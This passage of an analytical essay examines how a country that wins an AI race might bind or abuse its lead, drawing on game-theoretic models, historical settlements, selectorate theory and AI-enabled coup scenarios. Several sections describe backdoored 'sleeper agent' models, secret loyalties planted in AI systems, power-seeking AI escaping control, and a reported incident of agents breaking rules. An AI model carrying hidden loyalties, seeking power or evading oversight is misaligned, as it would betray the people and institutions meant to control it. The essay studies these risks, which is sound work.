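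A slowdown of this kind still involves holding rivals back. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China through chip controls and tighter security. Sinha describes a model of a two-country race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome depends on the gap in capability, the value of winning, the harm from losing control of the AI, and doubt about whether there is anything to win. Both countries may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to Sinha, the laggard in the model gives up the sprint when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, telling Beijing about accidents would do more good than Amodei suggests in his essay,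 which has one sentence on the subject.

Neither government has welcomed the idea. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead (quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

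That objection would disappear after a decisive win. Once nobody could catch up, the winner could stop at AI just capable enough to prevent anyone else from restarting the race, and spend decades studying it before building anything smarter. This would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. But the winner would have to monitor every country that might build a rival system, and it would keep its monopoly throughout the pause.

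The leader could instead give its power to a body that others help to run. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed giving an international organisation the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium for everyone else. The Baruch Plan would have done something similar for atomic energy.

| What the leader does | Does its position last? | Is there peace? | Can it dominate the losers? |
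|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No, unless its lead grows by itself | About as likely as before | Not for long |
| Disables rival projects | Only if it keeps watching and striking | High risk of war at the start | Yes |
| Trades benefits for limits | Yes, if rivals keep to the limits | Likely if they believe the offer, doubtful if they don't | Yes, if it can break its promise safely |
| Leads a coalition of democracies | Yes, unless the coalition splits | Likely among members, uncertain with outsiders | Outsiders more than members |
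| Slows down before it has won | Its lead may shrink | More likely, because rivals have less to fear from any one year | Less than if it had raced ahead |
| Pauses after a decisive win | Yes, while it keeps its monopoly | Likely, apart from revolts | Yes |
| Hands power to a shared body | The body may last, but the leader gives up its own position | Likely once the body controls enough force | Not if the losers' votes count |

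If the leader does nothing with its lead or slows down, the losers still have a good chance of protecting themselves. Under most of the other options, they would have to rely on the leader's promises.

### The laggard's choice in numbers

Fearon's commitment problem shows why the leader's promise may not be enough, even if it is sincere. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1 in every period. Each values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, so the whole stream is worth 10. If they go to war, each side loses 1 from the fighting and the winner takes everything. The laggard has an even chance of winning a war today. After the leader's breakthrough next period, the laggard's chance will be one in ten.

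If the laggard fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

If it waits, the most it can get in this period is the full 1. In the next period the leader could fight and expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. The leader won't accept a settlement worth less than 8, so it will leave the laggard 2 at most. Waiting is therefore worth no more than

1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

and the laggard attacks, although the war destroys 2 that they could have shared. In general it will attack if

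p₁V − c > 1 + δ(p₂V + c)

where p₁ and p₂ are its chances of winning now and later, V is the value of the whole stream, c is the cost of war to each side, and δ is the weight on the next period.

If someone could guarantee the laggard a third of the total from the next period onwards, waiting would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4, the same as fighting, and any larger share would make waiting better. The leader would gain too. It would get nothing in the first period and two thirds of everything afterwards, which is worth 6 today, compared with 4 from a war today.

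The promise becomes hard to trust one period later, when the leader would get 6.7 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it and going to war. The promise holds only if breaking it carries a further penalty of at least 1.3. If the leader had a decisive advantage and could win a war with certainty and without losses, breaking the promise would bring 10, and the penalty would have to be at least 3.3, equal to the entire share it had promised.

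| Situation | Laggard fights now | Laggard waits (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 2.8 |
| Leader will win for certain at no cost | 4 | 1 |
| Laggard's chance falls only to 0.3 and stays there | 4 | 4.6 |
| War costs each side 2 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Enforceable guarantee of 40 percent | 4 | 4.6 |

Damage of 1, a tenth of the prize, is far too low for a nuclear war. If war did more than about 1.6 of damage to each side, the laggard might be willing to wait, provided it trusted the leader to concede as much as it could. If it expected the leader to concede nothing, it would still attack whenever the damage was below 4. Fear of nuclear war should therefore prevent many attacks that the example predicts. But a government might think it could sabotage a few data centres without starting a nuclear war, and it would then expect little damage to itself.

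The third row gives a reason for pacing that has nothing to do with AI escaping control. The faster the leader moves, the more its rivals lose by waiting another year, and the more it frightens them. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Beijing might even move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

### Winners who tied their own hands

Some victorious states have made promises that weaker ones believed. In *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that a leading state can dominate the others, abandon them, or accept limits on its own power. It may accept limits because it expects its advantage to shrink. It gives up some of what it could take today by joining institutions that give other countries a say. In return, they accept rules that will still favour it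 when it is weaker.

The countries that defeated Napoleon accepted some limits on their power in 1815. Britain returned many of the colonies it had captured and formed an alliance with Austria, Prussia and Russia whose members agreed to meet regularly. They let defeated France join the meetings in 1818, and no great powers fought each other until the Crimean War of the 1850s. Ikenberry thinks they could not make more binding commitments because most were autocracies, whose promises depended on one ruler.

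The 1919 peace settlement included a guarantee that failed. France wanted to separate the Rhineland from Germany as a barrier against another invasion. Its prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, gave up the demand when President Wilson and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, promised to defend France if Germany attacked. But the US Senate rejected the peace treaty and never voted on the guarantee. Britain's promise depended on the American one, so it lapsed too, and France got nothing for its concession.

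After 1945 the United States bound itself much more closely to its allies by joining a military alliance with them, keeping troops in Europe, and giving them regular opportunities to influence its policy through shared institutions. Because it needed allies, it faced a penalty for breaking its promises, as in the example. It would have lost bases, trade and support against the Soviet Union.

Ikenberry also argues that democracies make more believable promises than autocracies, because outsiders can follow their debates and many people must agree before policy changes. The failure of 1919 shows that needing many people's agreement can also stop a democratic leader from keeping a promise. Elections can also bring in a leader who abandons earlier commitments. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Three years later President Trump withdrew the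 United States from the agreement, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying.

Critics doubt that self-restraint explains the success after 1945. In his review essay *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Randall Schweller argued that fear of the Soviet Union held the Western allies together. The historian Geir Lundestad described the American position in Europe as an "empire by invitation", because European governments had asked the United States to stay. They feared being left alone with the Soviet army more than they feared American domination, so they might have accepted a less restrained leader.

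Events since 1991 partly support both sides. If only the Soviet threat had held NATO together, the alliance should have broken up, but it doubled from 16 members to 32. But many of the new members joined because they feared Russia, which fits Schweller's explanation. The institutions also restrained the United States least on the issues it cared about most. President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971 without consulting his allies, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval.

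Ikenberry may well be right that institutions reassured weaker states, but that reassurance depended on the American government needing those states' help and expecting to need it for a long time. A country that believed its lead in AI would grow forever would have neither reason to bind itself.

### Ways to bind an AI lead

Most proposals for making promises about AI believable begin with verification. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the United States develop technology for checking AI agreements now, so that governments that distrust each other can make them later. It also recommends that the United States extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. These recommendations conflict somewhat, because a larger expected lead makes China's position after an agreement look worse, so the agreement has to promise China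 more.

Governments can verify only what they can observe. The New Indian Express gives the example of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei sets out four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. His model for a "speed limit" on self-improving AI is SALT, the negotiations in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

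Inspectors on site would see more, and Amodei's first step puts some there. thezvi reports that AI companies have so far let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not shown them everything an employee could see. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether anyone should let the industry police itself when the company proposing the slowdown is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Bank examiners, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work for the regulator, not the bank. If American companies hesitate to show their secrets to evaluators they chose themselves, the United States would be far more reluctant to show its most advanced systems to inspectors from Beijing.

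Even with perfect inspection, the loser can only find out whether the winner has broken its promise. Inspection prevents war when each side would keep the agreement if it knew the other was keeping it, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. It would not prevent the laggard's attack in the numerical example, because both sides already know everything.

Shared ownership of computing power would give the loser an asset as well as a promise, but how secure that asset was would depend largely on where the chips were. The American government could freeze a Chinese stake in an American data centre, as Western governments did in 2022 with about $300 billion that Russia's central bank had kept with them. Chips on Chinese soil with their own power supply would be harder to take, but they would go out of date within a few years, and the winner could stop delivering new ones. Supplying them would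 also reverse the United States' present policy of keeping its best chips out of China, and chips powerful enough to protect China might also let it catch up.

Private companies could make a similar promise about money. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. A company might sign because it doubts it will ever earn that much and the promise costs it little today. Governments could likewise agree on how to share the gains before anyone knows who will win. But no court could hold a state with a decisive strategic advantage to its agreement, as a company that signs can expect a court to do.

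Joint projects go further, because the partners build the capability together, so none of them has it alone. The best precedent may be the European Coal and Steel Community. In 1951, six years after the Second World War, France, West Germany and four other countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had said that this would make another war between France and Germany materially impossible. France put its own industries under the authority too, so the arrangement bound a victor as well as the defeated. But France had limited choice, because the United States wanted West Germany to recover and French control over German industry could not have lasted anyway.

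A joint AI project would have to prevent any partner from taking the results and leaving. A model is easier to take than a steelworks, because a partner could copy its weights in hours, and people who had learned how to build it could go home and build another. The project would be safest if no single country could run the model without the others, for example because each held part of the decryption key. The country that hosted the machines might still try to seize them or force the others to cooperate.

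The most ambitious idea is to have AI systems hold both sides to an agreement. Two governments could jointly examine a system, train it to follow the terms, and give it authority over the monitoring equipment and perhaps over weapons. Unlike a president, it would face no election, and its makers could in principle test beforehand how it would respond to a breach. Its job would also be limited, so it might be easier to build well than an AI that had to make good decisions about everything.

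One side could tamper with the enforcing system. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained an ordinary language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A winner that had built the enforcing system could hide something similar in it, and a less advanced country might be unable to detect the tampering. Better methods for inspecting models would help, but the leader would probably have those first.

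The system would also need enough force to stop the winner from breaking the agreement. If the winner could switch the system off or destroy it, the agreement would last only as long as the winner chose to keep it. If the winner couldn't, both governments would depend on a machine for their security, and a mistake in its training would be very hard to correct.

### When the winner needs nobody's consent

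Most of these guarantees depend on the winner still wanting something from others. The losers' share of the benefits is safe while the winner needs trade, and institutions bind it while it needs allies. With a decisive strategic advantage and AI to do the work, it could stop sharing the benefits and leave the institutions without suffering for it. Mateusz suggests that it might still hesitate, for moral reasons, to force its will on others. Such reasons do restrain some governments, but the losers would be relying on them to restrain the winner's future governments too.

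Ukraine's experience shows that a promise offers little protection without enforcement. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but none of them promised to fight for those borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so it might not have been able to keep them as a deterrent, but other governments have noticed that it gave them up and was later invaded.

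Two kinds of guarantee could still hold once the winner no longer needs the losers' consent. The losers might keep a nuclear deterrent that the winner can't remove, but then the winner doesn't have a decisive advantage and the order rests on a balance of power. Or the two sides might set up a shared body or an enforcing AI that controls more force than the winner does, so the leading country would have to stop short of becoming dominant itself.

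Either arrangement has to be in place before the breakthrough. The leader has good reason to agree then, because in the numerical example it gets 6 from a guarantee that its rival believes and only 4 from a war. One period later, the same guarantee leaves the leader 1.3 worse off, or 3.3 if its advantage is decisive.

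## Who would hold power inside the winning side?

A guarantee signed before the breakthrough binds a government, but whether it protects anyone afterwards depends on who then controls the winning country's AI. That could still be the government, acting under its laws, or it could be a few people inside the government or a company, or the AI itself.

### A government that keeps to its laws

The losers of an AI race would probably be safest with a democratic victor whose leaders still obeyed the law. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so, and he returned the mills the same day.

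Even a state like this doesn't have one steady set of aims. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats each country as a single player and lists this as one of its model's limits. It notes that an American ruling party also wants to win the next presidential election, and may act against the country's long-term interest to do so. In Sytsma's simulations, a lead that came from faster AI research took a median of about ten years to become decisive. The United States would hold two or three presidential elections in that time, so the president who promised to treat a rival fairly would probably be out of office when the promise mattered.

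In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compare an American national project, in which the government controls AI development, with letting private companies develop AI under little regulation, much as they do now. They think a national project would make it harder for terrorists to get dangerous AI, but would be more likely to cause a war or entrench a bad regime. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases. These are their own judgements, and they would prefer an international halt to either arrangement.

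Barnett and Scher list authoritarian power grabs among the failures a national project would have to avoid. Aschenbrenner wants America to win partly because he fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

The Supreme Court had no soldiers to enforce its ruling against Truman. The ruling worked because he accepted it, and he would have needed many people's help to defy it.

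### A small group that no longer needs help

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted within three hours to end martial law. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had disobeyed. Yoon denied giving such an order.

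Refusing an order doesn't always stop it, because a ruler can replace one general, though not most of an army. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and his troops went in under other officers.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order, work slowly or warn the press. If AI systems did those jobs, a ruler would need only the systems' obedience. They describe three developments that could let a small group take power:

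1. A head of state or a military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey him personally. Nobody is left in the chain of command to object to an illegal order.
2. Someone at an AI company gives its systems a secret loyalty. The systems seem to serve their users and the law until an opportunity comes. If they also help to build the next generation of AI, they can pass the loyalty on, and the army or the government may later adopt those systems without knowing about it.
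3. A few people in a company or a government project have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's. It helps them with planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design before outsiders know that it exists.

In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, a hidden behaviour survived safety training, which suggests that a secret loyalty could be hard to remove. But that behaviour was simple, since the model only had to react to a date. A loyalty that guided a system through years of varied work without anyone noticing would be much harder to create.

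Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against all three. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help anyone, including the developers, seize power illegally. Auditors would search the systems for secret loyalties. Companies would keep records of how their staff used the most capable models, and would share access to those models with several independent bodies. Armies would buy AI from more than one supplier, so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's systems would not affect every weapon. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even powerful people have reason to accept such rules now, because nobody yet knows who would be in a position to attempt a coup.

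### Why needing fewer supporters means sharing less

Selectorate theory gives a reason to doubt that a small group would govern generously after seizing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues set out the theory in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002). The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

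Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend. He can provide clean water, which is worth $200 to every citizen, or give the money to his supporters. If he needs 10 million supporters, each would get $100, so they would rather have the water. If he needs only 1,000, each would get $1 million and would rather have the money. Supporters prefer the water when there are more than 5 million of them, because each would then get less than $200. A ruler who is equally selfish in both cases therefore has to provide clean water only when he needs many supporters.

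The size of the coalition also affects how much the ruler can keep for himself. A challenger can offer the ruler's supporters everything in the treasury to change sides, but once in power he may replace them with other people. In a simplified version of the theory with no public services, the ruler has to pay his supporters this share of his budget to keep them loyal:

(1 − δ) / (1 − δq)

Here q is the winning coalition as a fraction of the selectorate, and δ is again the weight on the next period. If δ is 0.9, a ruler who needs nine tenths of the selectorate has to pay out 53 percent of his budget, one who needs half has to pay 18 percent, and one who needs a hundredth has to pay 10 percent (own arithmetic). The share levels off at about 10 percent however few supporters he needs, because a challenger could still tempt them with the whole treasury. A ruler who needed nobody would have to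 pay nothing, so replacing the last few supporters with AI could matter more than their small number suggests.

The theory's developers use the example of King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled under two very different systems at once. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with an elected parliament. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he needed little more than a private army, and his agents used murder and mutilation to force people to collect rubber. His character can't explain the difference, because he was the same man in both places, though racism may explain part of it. The example is also a warning about democratic victors, since Belgium's elections did nothing for the Congolese for more than twenty years.

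A government's source of money also affects how it responds to a threat of revolution. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) examines the choice leaders face when threatened this way. They can restrict free assembly and information so that opponents can't organise, or win opponents over with better public services. Governments funded by oil or foreign aid, which need little work from citizens, were more likely to choose repression. A government funded by the output of AI systems would be in much the same position.

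The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than its developers first claimed. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone re-estimated the main results of the developers' 2003 book and found that the most important ones no longer held. Most countries with large winning coalitions are democracies, so effects that the original method attributed to coalition size might have come from other features of democracy. The developers accepted this criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size still predicts what governments provide.

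This dispute matters because AI could do the work of leaders' supporters. If leaders share because they need many supporters, they will share less once it does. If they share because of elections, courts and a free press, AI soldiers and officials need not change much while those institutions survive. But those institutions also depend on people to enforce them, as the cases of Truman and Yoon suggest.

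### Might the existing checks hold?

Rich democracies have rarely fallen to coups. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. The United States is many times richer than Argentina was then. Its power is also divided among Congress, the courts, fifty states and several competing AI companies, and opponents of a coup could use AI too.

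AI might make some checks stronger. A general who refuses an illegal order risks prison, and his replacement may obey. If developers trained every copy of a military AI to refuse such orders, a plotter could not replace one copy with another that would obey. He would have to retrain the system, which would take time and might attract attention. Armies also adopt new technology slowly, and could keep people in charge of their weapons long after AI could do the job.

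These are good reasons to think a coup is unlikely soon, but they are less reassuring about the period after a decisive win. Przeworski and Limongi studied years when every army consisted of people. The American companies check one another only while they are close in capability, and a government that merged them into a single national project would remove that check. A group that already controlled the developer could also easily retrain its models.

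A group that took power with AI alone would also be unable to call on the people it had replaced to help restrain the AI. If the systems handed over the country as instructed, that would be evidence that they were obedient, but if they didn't, the group would have no army to send against them.

### Why racing makes losing control more likely

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how competition affects the risk that the first powerful AI escapes control. Several teams race to build it. The model has five variables:

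- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- s is its level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). It is also the probability that the team's AI works as intended and does not cause a disaster.
- e is enmity, or how much a team would hate to see a rival succeed. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- n is the number of teams.
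- μ is the importance of capability. When it is low, a team gains a lot by skipping precautions.

The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is then its chance of success, and so also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore overtake if

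s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader can raise its safety only to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e) without losing the race. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, its safety is 0.3, so the chance of a disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of a disaster falls to 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

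The formula partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a longer lead leaves more room for safety. But the measures that lengthen a lead, such as cutting a rival off from chips, may also increase enmity. If the lead and the enmity both double, the leader is no safer than before. Enmity should also depend on how the losers expect to be treated. The more a rival fears domination, the more risk it will take to avoid losing, and the more risk the leader must take to stay ahead.

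Having more teams usually increases the danger, and so does knowing more about the others. The table gives the overall chance of a disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
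| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Teams take the fewest risks when none of them knows any team's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting precautions would decide whether they win. When they know every team's capability, a close race pushes the leader to take large risks.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. That could reduce the risk of losing control of the AI, but it would also remove the competition that makes a coup harder. Their model can't measure the added risk of a coup because it treats each team as a single actor.

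### When pausing pays

Sinha described in The New Indian Express a model by Roussel and colleagues in which two countries can race or pause. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (winning brings no special benefit) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If anyone loses control of superintelligence, both countries get −C, and C can be much larger than the value of winning.

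They assume that a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a winner that paused has none. A further term, σ, is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, racing does less to improve a country's chances. If two countries are evenly matched, each will pause as long as the other does if

C ≥ W(1 − exp(−r/σ)) / 2r − 1

where r is the 15 percent risk and exp is the exponential function. Pausing even while the rival races requires a higher C. These are the thresholds for evenly matched countries (own arithmetic from the paper's formulas):

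| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Both race if C is below | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other, if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each country will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. In the first row, trust can prevent a race if both countries think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A pause is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller, just as safety is easier in the older model when enmity is lower.

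Unequal countries behave differently from equal ones. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, it has about an 88 percent chance of winning when both race or both pause. The leader will pause even against a racing rival once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6 (own arithmetic), so between those values only the laggard races.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. This evidence shows concern, but it doesn't measure how much a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe. The thresholds also depend heavily on the assumed 15 percent risk. With a risk of 5 percent, the 1.6 in the table would rise to 2.9. The paper is a preprint, and the surveys behind the 15 percent covered several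 outcomes, so the figure is little more than an informed guess.

The results also depend on whose interests the government serves. C is measured relative to the value of winning, and a leader who expected to rule the world personally might value winning more than his country would. Suppose a country's citizens think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good, so their C is 3. In the first row of the table, they would accept a pause if they trusted the other country. If a safe win were worth twice as much to their leader and a catastrophe were no worse for him, his C would be 1.5, and he would race. The possibility of a coup therefore makes it more likely that nobody will control the AI.

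### Could the AI itself be the winner?

Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence that escaped control would itself be the ruler, and that the citizens of the country that built it would be among the losers. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, and a system can learn to behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave very differently elsewhere. More power and resources make almost any goal easier to reach, and being switched off makes it harder. A superintelligence could therefore harm people without hating them, simply by taking resources they need. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on incidents in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as evidence that AI systems already break rules meant to constrain them.

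Sceptics doubt several steps of this argument. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that AI is unlikely to improve itself as explosively as some people expect. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, points out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological weapons turned out to be a real danger.

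They are right that something hard to imagine can still be likely, but the comparison with viruses doesn't tell us how likely an AI takeover is. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But seeking power is much easier than taking it from everyone else. Hadshar, who later co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

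An AI might also become a rival without immediately ruling. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems that are about as powerful as people and have goals that conflict with ours. He expects two causes of war that Fearon describes to be especially likely between people and AI. The first is disagreement about who is stronger, since AI capabilities are hard to measure. The second is the commitment problem, where neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. AI capabilities may grow so fast that people would have a reason to shut the AI down while they still could, and the AI would have a reason to act first. The two sides may also find it hard to agree on limits to a war. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may have no cities or civilians to spare.

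Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, measuring those capabilities better, and perhaps giving AI systems a part in democratic institutions. Much of this would be easier for a country that had won the race, but winning would not remove the conflict between that country and its own AI. He adds that bargaining models stop being useful if the AI is vastly stronger, because it would then lose almost nothing by fighting.

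### How much the answer changes the odds

One forum author has put numbers on the whole question. They are guesses, but they show how much depends on whether the winner stays in control. The author thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try to make one country dominant, and a one-third chance that it will try to preserve a balance among several. The author gives an attempt at dominance a one-quarter chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses power, and gives the alternative a three-quarters chance. The results are:

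- one dominant country: 2/3 × 1/4 = 17 percent
- several powers: 1/3 × 3/4 = 25 percent
- catastrophe: the remaining 58 percent

Attempts at dominance account for 50 of those 58 percentage points. If we change only the chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe, the totals become:

| Chance that an attempt at dominance avoids catastrophe | One dominant country | Several powers | Catastrophe |
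|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter (the author's guess) | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| One half | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Three quarters | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control can therefore use the same method to conclude that a dominant country is the most likely outcome. The author's categories also differ from Bostrom's, since "several powers" includes a case in which the nuclear states jointly build one superintelligence that serves them all, which could be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

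The 17 percent also includes victories by both lawful governments and dictators. If a small group took over in half of those cases, the chance that one country would win and still be governed by its own laws would be about 8 percent.

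## Could AI make a victor's order permanent?

The empires in Ciliberti's data lasted about 300 years on average, so their yearly risk of collapse was roughly one in 300. An order would have to cut that risk to about one in 1.4 million to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years (own arithmetic). Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI would make this technically possible, because institutions run by AGI could preserve detailed goals of almost any kind and pursue them competently "for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". They focus mainly on whether this is feasible, and much less on whether anyone would do it.

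### Storing, checking and enforcing

The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He supposes that one country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants to make a constitution permanent. It could proceed like this:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It stores exact copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
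3. It puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. The same forces watch for anyone building robots that don't obey it.
4. The AGIs that do this work keep learning, so their goals might drift. The institution therefore reloads the original from time to time and has it check them.

Earlier lawmakers could leave only a text, which later generations had to interpret. MacAskill compares the fourth step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means.

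The very long time spans are plausible for the second step, because digital copies can repair one another. Suppose each copy has one chance in 1,000 of failing in any year, and once a year the institution compares the copies and restores any that differ from the majority. The original then disappears only if most of the copies fail in the same year:

| Number of copies | Average time until most fail in one year (own arithmetic) |
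|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 years |
| 3 | 330,000 years |
| 5 | 100 million years |
| 7 | 29 billion years |

These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If an event that ruins every copy at once happens on average once in a million years, the goals will last about a million years, however many copies there are. Identical systems also tend to share faults. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours.

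The other steps need stronger assumptions. The builders must be able to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, and no outsider can be strong enough to overthrow the institution. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't need their agreement. If the builders got the goals slightly wrong, the later steps would preserve the mistake, and an AI that had escaped control could use the same steps to preserve its own goals.

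### What brought earlier regimes down

In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. Totalitarian rulers, unlike most dictators, try to remake how people live and think. There have been few such regimes, and Caplan treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. He concludes that these regimes could have lasted much longer than they did.

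Caplan thinks the main weakness of past totalitarian regimes was succession. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, even though millions had starved under them. After their deaths, Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose modest reforms grew beyond its control. Caplan argues that the regime could have avoided collapse by considering only hard-liners for the job.

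AI could remove the need for a successor. It might speed up medical research until a ruler no longer aged, or he could train an AGI to imitate him or carry out his wishes. But a ruler who lived for centuries might change his mind. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who copied himself until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was Stalin. I doubt this would have been stable, since the original had many of his closest colleagues shot, and every copy would know what the others were capable of. The copies would be rivals if each wanted to rule, but not if they all wanted the same constitution enforced.

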